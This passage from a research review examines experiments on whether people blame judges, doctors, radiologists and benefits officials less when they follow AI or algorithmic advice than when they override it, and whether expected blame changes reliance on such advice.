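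This method, called *mediation analysis*, has the same weakness here as in the bank experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned the advice but not participants' beliefs. Someone angry about the pedestrian's death might have blamed the judge first and then concluded that the judge should have thought harder. A general dislike of judges, or some other attitude, might also lead people both to blame the judge more and to say that the judge hadn't done the job. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight probably influenced the answers, and their checks suggested that the result was not especially robust.

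A better test would vary how much thought the judge appeared to give the case. One group could read that the judge studied the case file for two hours before agreeing with the algorithm, and another that the judge agreed after a minute. If abdication causes blame, people should blame the second judge more. Ozer and colleagues recommend that judges be able to explain why an algorithm influenced them instead of repeating its conclusion, but their experiment didn't test whether an explanation would help.

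### A reviewer who mostly confirms

The experiment by Liu and Li, described earlier, suggests the opposite. The legal decision in their story had given too little weight to mitigating information. As the AI system took over more of the work, the 300 participants held the human reviewer less responsible and the AI system more responsible.

| What the AI system did | Human reviewer (1 to 7) | AI system (1 to 7) |
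|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The drop between the first two versions is about 1.3 standard deviations, whereas the largest effect on the judge's blame in the probation experiment was an increase of 0.28. In the third version, participants held the AI system more responsible than the human who had confirmed its recommendation.

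Participants also rated how far the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement. The rating fell from 5.66 in the first version to 3.88 in the third, and people who gave lower ratings tended to hold the reviewer less responsible. In the probation experiment, by contrast, people who thought the decision reflected the algorithm's evaluation rather than the judge's tended to blame the judge more.

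The difference may come from each official's duties. The public expects a judge to decide the case, so a judge who defers to an algorithm has neglected the job. A reviewer whose main task is to look for procedural errors may have done everything the job required. If so, observers see deferring to AI as abdication only when they think the official had a duty to judge independently. Liu and Li didn't ask whether the reviewer should have done more, so this explanation is untested.

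If the explanation is right, superiors who want officials to sign the tool's drafts could redefine the officials' job. For example, a department could tell referees that their job is only to check the drafts for missing dates and signatures. This might protect the referees from blame more than the tool itself does, but it might also draw attention to whoever wrote the instructions.

Liu and Li's study has serious limitations. It had no version without AI, so the closest baseline is the version in which the reviewer used AI to find documents. That reviewer assessed the evidence alone and made the mistake personally, whereas in the other versions the AI system made it first. Part of the drop in rated responsibility may therefore reflect who made the original mistake. The rating also combined five questions, covering legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors as well as blame, so blame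 alone could have dropped by a larger or smaller amount.

The participants were all between 18 and 35 and lived in one city. The researchers considered 318 people and excluded 18, and their records don't show why or whether those 18 had already read a version of the story. Excluding 18 people is unlikely to have produced differences this large, but the gaps in the records are a reason to replicate the study.

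### When the public judges the authority

Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, ran a survey experiment on administrative errors with 1,098 Chinese citizens. Participants blamed government authorities less when AI had made the error, or had assisted with the decision, than when humans had made it. Comparing AI-assisted decisions with human ones is close to comparing officials who follow AI advice with officials who decide alone, so this is the most direct evidence that AI can reduce blame in government.

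People blamed the authorities more when they were told how deserving the victim was. An agency might therefore lose any protection from blame that relying on AI gives it once a newspaper interviews a sympathetic victim. In the Nevada example, the public might be fairly calm about a software error in an anonymous case, but much less so after reading about a claimant who fell behind on her rent.

In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) found no such reduction in blame among 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public organisations as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. This casts doubt on the idea that AI reduces blame mainly by removing the suspicion of prejudice. People may think that a public body has a duty to treat citizens equally and fails in that duty when it discriminates,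 whether or not anyone involved was prejudiced.

However, participants assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm than when an outside developer had built it. The researchers warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. Nevada's department might receive less blame for a faulty Google-run tool than for one its own staff had written, even if it had checked both equally carefully.

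Neither study shows how people would judge the official who signed the decision. An authority chooses the tool and writes the rules for using it, while the referee may have had no say in either. The public could excuse the department because the software failed and still blame the referee for not noticing. It could also blame the department and excuse the referee, if it thought the department had given referees a bad tool and too little time.

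If authorities do receive less blame but individual officials don't, the department's leaders would gain more from the tool than the referees who have to use it. The leaders might press referees to sign, wrongly believing that the tool protects everyone. This inference combines results from different countries, though, and an experiment that measured blame for both the department and the referee would be much better evidence.

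Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked who should answer for public decisions made with AI. Citizens thought it more legitimate for humans to do so than for AI systems, and preferred the officials who operated a system to the developers who built it. An official who has to answer for a decision isn't necessarily to blame for it, because they might give a good explanation. But the result suggests that the public would look to someone like the referee first.

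### Why the results conflict

Differences between countries are the simplest explanation for these conflicting results, but an unlikely one, because AI also reduced blame in an American study. Tao and colleagues studied Chinese citizens, and Liu and Li work at Chinese institutions, whereas the experiments that found no reduction took place in the United States and the Netherlands. Chinese citizens might trust AI more or think officials have less discretion. But Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked a representative sample of Americans about military drones and mistakes that killed civilians. Participants blamed the human operator less as the machine became more autonomous. Two of the three researchers also worked on the probation experiment, so differences between research teams are also an unlikely explanation.

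Differences in who was being blamed don't fully explain the conflicting results either. Tao and colleagues and Alon-Barkat and colleagues both asked about public bodies, but only Tao and colleagues found a reduction in blame. Zwald and colleagues and Ozer and colleagues both asked about an individual, and their results also differed. The target of the blame matters more for deciding how to use each result than for explaining the conflict.

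The findings may differ partly because the harms differ. A death, an administrative error and discrimination provoke different reactions, and people may more readily accept a technical excuse for a clerical mistake than for unequal treatment. This could explain why the Chinese and Dutch studies disagree, though they also differ in country and in what they compared.

In the probation story, the judge harmed someone by being too lenient. Ozer and colleagues couldn't test the opposite mistake, because nobody can know whether a person in prison would have committed a crime if released. They note that the public may judge wrongful release and wrongful imprisonment differently.

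In the surveys by Lima and colleagues, participants assigned slightly more responsibility when the statements concerned the defendant's rights than when they concerned preventing another crime. The researchers suggest this is because the decision affects the defendant's rights directly, whereas a new crime also depends on the defendant. A referee who wrongly cuts off a benefit also harms the claimant directly, so the public might blame the referee more than a judge whose mistake led to harm only because someone else drove drunk.

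The questions also varied. Ozer and colleagues asked about blame, Alon-Barkat and colleagues about responsibility, and Liu and Li about a mixture of the two. Questionnaires that make people divide a fixed total can create a trade-off between human and machine, but this doesn't explain the biggest disagreement, because Liu and Li used separate ratings for each party, as did Ozer and colleagues.

The degree of automation explains more of the results than the other differences do. The judge in the probation story considers a recommendation and makes the decision. In the studies by Zwald and colleagues and by Liu and Li, the human's rating fell as the machine took over more of the work. Similarly, in the hospital experiment described earlier, participants held the nurse much less responsible only when the nurse had no control over the AI system. Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed a user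 less when the AI system, rather than the user, chose to commit the crime.

Automation doesn't fully explain the reduced blame, because Tao and colleagues found less blame even when AI had only assisted. The findings about the nurse and the legal reviewer also seem to conflict. Participants held the reviewer less responsible once the AI system drafted the recommendation, even though the reviewer, unlike the nurse with no control, could still reject it. People may care about how much of the thinking the human did as well as whether the human could have rejected the AI's recommendation.

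### The closest case to an individual approver

The probation experiment is the most direct evidence on whether an individual who approves an AI's advice can expect less blame. In it, one official has full authority to reject the advice, and the experiment compares following the algorithm with deciding alone and with overriding it. Its samples resemble the US population, and the researchers repeated the main comparison. None of the other studies of public decisions has all of these features.

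The results of the second probation study make it unlikely that AI advice would weaken a refusal by reducing the public's blame. In the model of refusal, F (the blame for following) had to fall by about a sixth before the referee signed. The largest reduction that seems plausible from the study is about 2 points out of 100. That would be a sixth only if the judge who decided alone had received about 12 points of blame, which would be surprisingly little after a death.

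Liu and Li's study is a better guide for an official who has little to do except confirm the AI system's work. Measured from the bottom of the scale, ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell by about a quarter when the AI system drafted the recommendation, and by more than a third when it did most of the analysis. If F fell by either amount, the referee in the model would sign. This is only an illustration, because survey ratings aren't units of expected blame, but it suggests that how a department divides the work between referee and tool could matter more than whether it introduces the tool.

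## How mock jurors judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice

A doctor whom a jury finds negligent can owe a patient a great deal of money, whereas public blame for a judge or a benefits official has no fixed consequence. In American malpractice cases, jurors broadly decide whether a reasonable doctor could have acted the same way in the circumstances. Researchers can ask potential jurors almost exactly that question, so the answers are easier to interpret than general ratings of blame. Medicine also has the most developed experiments on whether following an AI system's advice brings less blame than overriding it.

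### An unusual dose of chemotherapy

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from using AI systems that tailor treatment to the patient. The law favours standard care, so a doctor who followed an unusual recommendation would take a legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether potential jurors judge doctors this way.

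Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely uses an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or five times as much, 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

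| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overrode the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient got the standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Patient got the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the patient got. This was nearly twice the effect of giving the standard dose, which raised the rating by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. Participants thought a doctor who gave an unusual dose on the AI's advice was slightly more reasonable than one who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose.

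Some doctors expect guidelines to matter more than this. In *It's still 100% on me*, a 2026 interview study, a doctor who had testified in a malpractice case said that going against professional guidelines because an AI tool recommended it would carry the same legal risk as doing so because a colleague did. Another said that hospital guidelines protect doctors from liability. They may be right about real lawsuits, because a judge can dismiss a case before it reaches a jury if the doctor clearly followed standard care. Most remaining cases settle, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

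About a third of the 2,060 people who completed the experiment failed comprehension checks, and the researchers excluded them. This left 401 people in the largest group and 284 in the smallest, which could have made the groups less comparable. But the results held when the researchers included everyone.

### A smaller effect three years later

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans. They also recruited 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent. Participants imagined that the patient had sued, with the doctors acting as medical experts in the case and everyone else as jurors.

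| | Followed the AI, standard dose | Followed the AI, nonstandard dose | Overrode the AI, standard dose | Overrode the AI, nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the doctors' second figure as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. Its statistical comparisons imply about 6.07.)

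All three groups thought a doctor who accepted a standard recommendation was more reasonable than one who rejected it. Among Americans, however, the difference was only 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in the original experiment. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It happened mostly because the rating of the doctor who rejected the standard recommendation rose from 3.87 to 4.74.

Americans may have become more tolerant of doctors who override AI systems, but the questionnaire had also changed. The later version described a lawsuit and asked what "other reasonably careful medical practitioners" could have done, rather than what a reasonable physician could have done. Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as evidence that the original pattern is stable over time. Its direction is stable, but the smaller figure is probably the better starting point for estimating how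 much an official gains by following advice.

When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, Americans rated following it and overriding it about equally. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two ratings statistically equivalent, but they set the threshold for equivalence at half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points, which is larger than the study's main result, the 0.71-point advantage. The 90% confidence interval for the difference is more informative. It runs from 0.10 points in favour of overriding to 0.36 in favour of following, so a large difference looks unlikely.

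The German doctors were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they did not think it less reasonable to follow the AI's advice to give five times the standard dose. If other professions are similar, an official might get more sympathy from colleagues than from the public. But these doctors all came from four university hospitals, and the researchers recruited fewer of them than planned.

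### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

Unlike ratings of reasonableness, verdicts show how many jurors would find against the doctor. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues asked for verdicts. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, more than 1,300 people read about a patient or a patient's family suing a radiologist. The radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one case and cancer in the other. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

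In some versions the radiologist had no AI system. In others, an AI system had examined the same scan and either missed the abnormality too or flagged it. Some participants also learned how often the system was wrong. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
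|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| AI also missed it | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| AI flagged it | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8 | 73.1 |

The radiologist missed the brain bleed in every version. When the AI had flagged it, the share of participants who sided with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was 6 points lower than with no AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

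Information about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, at least in the brain-bleed case. Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think of AI as "magic", but once they know it makes mistakes, they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it. This explains the effect of the 50% figure well, since ignoring a warning is easier to defend if half of the warnings are false.

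It explains the 1% figure less well, because that figure makes the AI look very reliable. Participants may instead have reasoned that a careful radiologist could easily have missed the bleed too, since the AI missed it despite being right 99% of the time when it calls a scan clear. This would fit Malle and colleagues' theory that people blame someone for an accident partly according to whether that person could have prevented it.

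### Protection for following and a penalty for overriding

An approver might look better after following advice than after overriding it for two quite different reasons. Following could *protect* the approver, by bringing less blame than making the same mistake with no adviser. Overriding could carry a *penalty*, by bringing more blame than making that mistake with no adviser. The gap between following and overriding is the sum of the two:

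gap = (no advice − following) + (overriding − no advice)

The chemotherapy experiments measured only the gap. As Tobia and colleagues point out, their results say nothing about how jurors would judge a doctor who had no AI advice. In the radiology experiment, the no-AI version makes it possible to separate the two parts:

- brain bleed: 22.9 points = 6.3 of protection + 16.6 of penalty
- cancer: 15.2 points = 1.7 of protection + 13.5 of penalty

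Most of the gap was therefore a penalty. The protection averaged 4 points across the two cases. A rough calculation, assuming groups of equal size, puts the true figure between 12 points of protection and 4 points of extra blame, so a modest protective effect remains possible. In the brain-bleed case, agreeing with the AI seems to have protected the radiologist substantially once participants knew that the AI rarely missed anything.

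Older experiments with computer decision aids disagree on whether following the aid reduces blame more than overriding it adds blame. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, had 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose decision turned out badly. Participants assigned less fault to a doctor who had agreed with the aid, or had followed it despite holding a different opinion, than to one who had used no aid. They assigned about as much fault to a doctor who had overridden the aid as to one who had used none. Doctors were therefore protected if they followed the aid but not penalized if they overrode it, the opposite of the radiology results.

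Participants in that experiment rated fault instead of giving a verdict, and many of them were students. People may also have expected less of a diagnostic program in 2006 than they expect of an AI system now, and so may have been more willing to forgive a doctor for ignoring it. The medical students accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers. This is some of the limited evidence that future professionals can tell how outsiders will judge them. If they can, the blame they expect may be fairly realistic.

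The most lifelike of these studies used a filmed trial. Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow mailed a DVD to 1,000 Americans who were eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The doctor in the film had to decide whether to operate on a patient with possible appendicitis. In some versions, the doctor used a scoring system that estimated how likely appendicitis was. All eight versions ended equally badly for the patient.

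The two accounts of the results differ on whether using the aid affected the verdict. The conference summary, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), states that jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who had ignored the aid when it pointed to appendicitis. The journal article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), reports that using the aid did not influence the verdict. Both report that jurors who found against the doctor wanted a harsher punishment if the doctor had defied the aid than if the doctor had heeded it. This last result rests on a fairly small group, the 249 jurors who found against the doctor.

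### The rejected advice was right

All of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the scenarios fixed the harm in advance, so the AI was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever the doctor overrode it. For example, the patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor overrode the AI would have been spared if the doctor had followed its advice. Participants may have blamed that doctor more for rejecting a correct warning, and might have reacted the same way if the warning had come from a nurse or a textbook.

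Adding a no-AI version doesn't solve this problem. Mock jurors judge a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed when an AI has flagged it than when there was no AI, but that doesn't show that they object to overriding an AI as such.

The confusion is almost unavoidable in a story with two options, one harmful and one safe. If the doctor chose the harmful option against advice, the advice must have been for the safe one. An experiment could avoid this by adding a third option. For example, the AI recommends drug A, the doctor prescribes drug B, and it later emerges that only drug C would have worked. Another version could make clear that the patient would have died whatever the doctor did. The chemotherapy and radiology experiments included neither version.

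The error rates provide a partial test. Participants who learned that half of the AI's flags were false still knew that this flag was correct, so the error rate should have made no difference if they cared only about whether the AI was right this time. In the brain-bleed case, it cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, so participants evidently considered whether the radiologist had good reason to doubt the AI at the time. In the cancer case, the share fell by less than 6 points, which could easily be chance.

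The confound also limits what the results imply for a doctor who hasn't decided yet and doesn't know whether the AI is right. Tobia and colleagues divide the risk of liability into two parts:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of being found liable if harm occurs

The experiments measure only how jurors judge doctors after a patient is harmed, but legal risk also depends on how likely the harm is. Suppose, for illustration, that when a patient is harmed, jurors find against 50% of doctors who followed the AI and 73% of those who overrode it. Overriding still carries less legal risk if it makes harm at least a third less likely, because 0.73 × ⅔ is about 0.49. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong therefore has little legal reason to follow it.

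Doctors who are merely unsure are in a different position, particularly when going along with the AI does them no harm. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm usually just orders another test. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that radiologists have too strong an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up as a result. Surden has a similar worry about judges and risk scores.

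### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein, Baird and their colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working changes the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about the same brain-bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

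In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the AI's result. About 75% of participants sided with the patient after the single reading, and 53% did after the double reading. The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, so a double reading may remove the penalty for overriding the AI. But these were separate experiments, and their participants may have differed.

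The study doesn't show why the double reading helped. Looking twice may have seemed more careful, in which case a second look after seeing the AI's result might have worked just as well. Or participants may have valued that the radiologist formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. Nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too, according to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed health care.

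A radiologist who has read the scan independently can hardly be accused of letting the AI decide. If the abdication argument is right, an independent first reading should therefore help most when the radiologist then agrees with the AI, but the study did not include that case.

### Dividing fault when an AI system can't be sued

A malpractice verdict on one doctor does not address the fault of the hospital, the patient or the AI's developer. In a mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, published in November 2026, participants divided fault in four stories about generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first learned a simplified legal definition, under which an action counted as fault only if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

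The weight-loss story is the closest to a case of AI advice. A user passed on an AI system's diet plan to a friend with kidney problems, and the plan harmed the friend. Participants assigned the AI some fault in only 9.5% of verdicts on this story, compared with 39.6% for the story about the leaked manuscript. They may be less inclined to fault an AI when its advice reaches the victim through a person. But the stories differed in many other ways, and the friend had ignored a warning to see a doctor.

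After the researchers ruled out the AI as a party, participants could have moved its share of the fault to the company that deployed it. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had faulted the AI, they moved at least some of that share to the user or the victim instead. Often they only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, but in a real case the user could still owe more.

Participants also tended to assign more fault to a party who had both the duty and the ability to prevent the harm. In 84% of comparisons between two parties who had unintentionally contributed to the harm, the one with more of these features received at least as much fault as the other, compared with about 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. Most approvers have both the duty and the ability, since their job is to check the recommendation and they can reject it.

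Finally, the researchers told participants how their percentages would translate into money. Under *joint and several liability*, for example, a victim can collect all of the compensation from any one party at fault, even if that party's share is only 1%. A professional whose share of the fault falls because of an AI system may therefore still have to pay the full amount. Learning about such payment rules rarely changed a verdict. Participants moved a share across a threshold that affected payment in 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only about rules without thresholds.

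The experiment has no version in which the user rejects the AI's advice, or without an AI. So it can show how fault shifts between parties when an AI is involved, but not whether following its advice protects anyone from blame.

### From doctors to officials

The radiology results suggest that people would judge the Nevada referee most harshly for overriding a correct recommendation. If the tool had recommended paying the claimant and the referee had cut off her benefits anyway, the file would contain a written warning that the referee had ignored. People might judge a referee who wrongly cut off benefits on the tool's recommendation no more harshly than one who made the same mistake without the tool.

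This finding is more favourable to following AI advice than that of the probation experiment, in which following an algorithm brought at least as much blame as overriding it. This may be because people expect judges to rely on their own judgement more than they expect doctors to. An official may seem more like a radiologist when checking whether a claimant's reported earnings match the tax records, and more like a judge when deciding whether a claimant had good cause to quit a job.

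The chemotherapy results are relevant when the tool's advice conflicts with the law. A referee who rejects a draft because it cites the wrong statute resembles a doctor who rejects a nonstandard dose and gives the standard one. In 2020, participants rated this doctor slightly worse than one who followed the AI, and in 2023 they rated the two about the same. So if overriding the tool ends in harm, following the rules may not be enough to make the decision look good. The referee has an advantage over the doctor, though, because a statute is easier to look up than the right dose for a particular patient.

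Officials face a different threat. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and a claimant who loses benefits normally appeals the decision instead of suing the referee. A referee has more reason to fear a reprimand or a bad performance review from managers than a verdict from jurors.

In the model of refusal, the penalty for overriding raises R, the blame for a refusal that later looks wrong. In the brain-bleed case, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was 56.3% with no AI and 72.9% when the radiologist overrode a correct flag, an increase of about 29%. If R rose from 100 by the same proportion, it would pass the threshold of 125 and the referee would sign. The increase in the cancer case was about 21%, so the referee would still refuse. As with the survey ratings, this is only an illustration.

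But the penalty, R, counts only if the refusal turns out to be wrong. An official who is certain that a batch of denials is unlawful expects q, the chance of being wrong, to be small, and can largely ignore R. The penalty would matter much more to an official who only suspects a problem with the files and can't prove it.

In these experiments, no hospital director ordered the doctors to accept the AI's advice. Jurors might have more sympathy for a doctor who defied such an order, or might see the order as an excuse for a doctor who obeyed it.

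The studies suggest that a department could make it less risky for referees to disagree with its tool by having them write down their own conclusion before they see the recommendation, and by publishing how often the tool is wrong. Writing down a conclusion first would take up much of the time the tool is meant to save. A department that mainly wanted referees' signatures could show them the recommendation first and not publish the error rate.

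## Whether expected responsibility changes what people do

Because ratings of blame can't show whether people act on the blame they expect, some researchers have changed what participants stood to lose from a mistake, or whom they could blame for it, and recorded what the participants did.

### Managers who had someone to blame

Aschauer and colleagues asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to play the head of a business that makes walking aids. An adviser, either a marketing expert or an AI system, forecast the next year's sales, and the manager could adjust the forecast. The researchers deliberately based the forecasts on a formula that works poorly when sales are rising, so the managers had good reason to adjust them. The managers also earned slightly more if their final forecast was accurate.

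If the final forecast missed by more than 10%, the board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. But some managers learned that they could skip the justification if they did not change the adviser's figure, however wrong the forecast turned out to be. The table shows how much managers changed the forecast on average.

| Adviser | No excuse for following | Excused from justifying if they followed |
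|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI system | 5.18% | 5.99% |

The excuse nearly halved the size of the changes that managers made to the marketing expert's forecast. Their average error rose from 17.0% to 18.4%, although that increase could be due to chance. The excuse did not reduce the size of the changes made by managers with an AI adviser, and their average error stayed at 17.0%.

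Aschauer and colleagues think managers expected their superiors to let them blame a human adviser more readily than an AI. This explanation is a little odd because the rules excused managers just as fully for following the AI. The difference between the two advisers also narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and only 23 managers advised by the marketing expert and 33 advised by the AI had the excuse. The experiment is decent evidence that people follow bad human advice to avoid answering for a decision, but weak evidence that they treat an AI system differently.

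The researchers also measured the adviser's social competence by asking managers how comfortable they felt interacting with it. Among managers who had the excuse, those who rated the AI low changed its forecast by 6.85%, and those who rated it high changed it by 4.48%. This result also falls short of significance (p = 0.071), and it comes from splitting an already small group in two. Aschauer and colleagues speculate that managers would more readily use a talking assistant as a scapegoat than software that only displays a number.

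Managers who had the excuse felt less responsible for the final forecast with either adviser, but with the AI they changed the forecast about as much as before. Similarly, in the drone study described earlier, the group that felt least responsible made the most rejections, though rejections were rare. In the refusal model, a fall in M may not be enough to make someone go along with bad advice.

The managers may just have wanted to avoid a writing task. Aschauer and colleagues reply that managers with that motive would have followed the AI too, but this depends on the difference between the advisers, which is uncertain. They also acknowledge that having to write two or three sentences of justification is a very mild threat compared with losing a reputation or a job.

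### Telling people that they are responsible

Cummings argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that automated aids can weaken their users' sense of moral responsibility. If this makes people careless, reminding them of their responsibility should make them check the advice more.

Psychologists tested related ideas with flight simulators long before current AI systems existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simple flying tasks, half of them with an automated aid. Students with the aid knew that it sometimes made mistakes and that their gauges never did. Even so, they followed the aid an average of 3.9 out of the six times its instructions contradicted the gauges.

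Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was strong (0.66), but it comes from 39 people who answered the question after the flights. They may have relied on the aid because they felt less responsible, or noticed how much they had relied on it and described themselves accordingly.

An experiment that assigns responsibility in advance avoids this problem. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran in 2000 with another flight simulation. People relied less on faulty automation when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots are already responsible for safety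 in their daily work, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. The same could be true of officials who already sign their decisions.

Kupfer and colleagues tested a similar reminder in hiring. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system that sometimes made mistakes. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who learned that they were responsible for the decision did not check the applicants' information more thoroughly than a control group. Learning that the system could make errors did lead participants to check more thoroughly.

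Skitka reports a similar pattern in a second experiment, with 144 students. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed. Teaching them about the mistakes people make with automation reduced that number from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. A memo reminding Nevada's referees that they are responsible for their rulings might therefore help less than a list of the tool's past errors.

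### Making mistakes cost money

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was usually a mistake.

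In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table compares them with participants who had no money at stake. The percentages are average shares of the six questions.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Requests for AI advice, out of 6 | Correct, with AI | Declined, with AI | Declined, without AI |
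|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | No | 5.44 | 10% | 1% | 17% |
| | Yes | 4.93 | 17% | 2% | 21% |
| Reminder at every question | No | 5.27 | 11% | 2% | 32% |
| | Yes | 4.53 | 16% | 8% | 41% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | – | 7% | 1% | 35% |
| | Yes | – | 14% | 7% | 39% |

When money was at stake, participants asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers. In the last two experiments, money did not change the accuracy of people without AI, so it seems to have helped mainly by making people less willing to follow the AI, not by making them try harder.

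Most people still relied on it. In the last experiment, participants who had both AI advice and money at stake answered 14% of the questions correctly and declined 7%, so they got about 79% wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out at an average loss of

6 questions × (0.79 − 0.14) × 10 cents = 39 cents.

Participants without AI got 27% right, declined 39%, and lost about 4 cents on average. Following the advice was therefore expensive, even in an experiment that paid only £0.30 for taking part.

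The penalty probably had a limited effect because participants didn't realise that the advice was wrong, so they had little reason to reject it. When Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence, people with money at stake rated theirs at 74 out of 100 with AI and 38 without it.

An official who wants to refuse an order already thinks the action is wrong, so a penalty for error might influence that official much more than it influenced people guessing about films. Losing 10 cents is also a poor substitute for public blame, and Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger stakes, or a threat to people's reputations, would reduce reliance further.

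### Officials who had evidence against the advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments that gave participants a clear reason to doubt the advice. Participants acted as board members of a Dutch high school who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score predicting future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. All were told that the scores were 95% accurate.

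The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to rely on. The table shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

People did not automatically defer to the algorithm in any of the experiments. The only statistically significant difference was among the civil servants, who followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a benefits scandal that involved an algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public organisations used algorithms, the difference was smaller and not significant (6.9% compared with 8.8%).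 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore think that those who had known were reacting to the scandal rather than showing a deeper distrust of algorithms.

These low percentages don't show that officials would readily override an AI system on their own judgement. Participants who rejected the score could still follow a human expert's advice, the human resources officer's written evaluation, and could have cited that officer if anyone had later complained. A Nevada referee who rejects the tool's draft may have no second adviser to cite.

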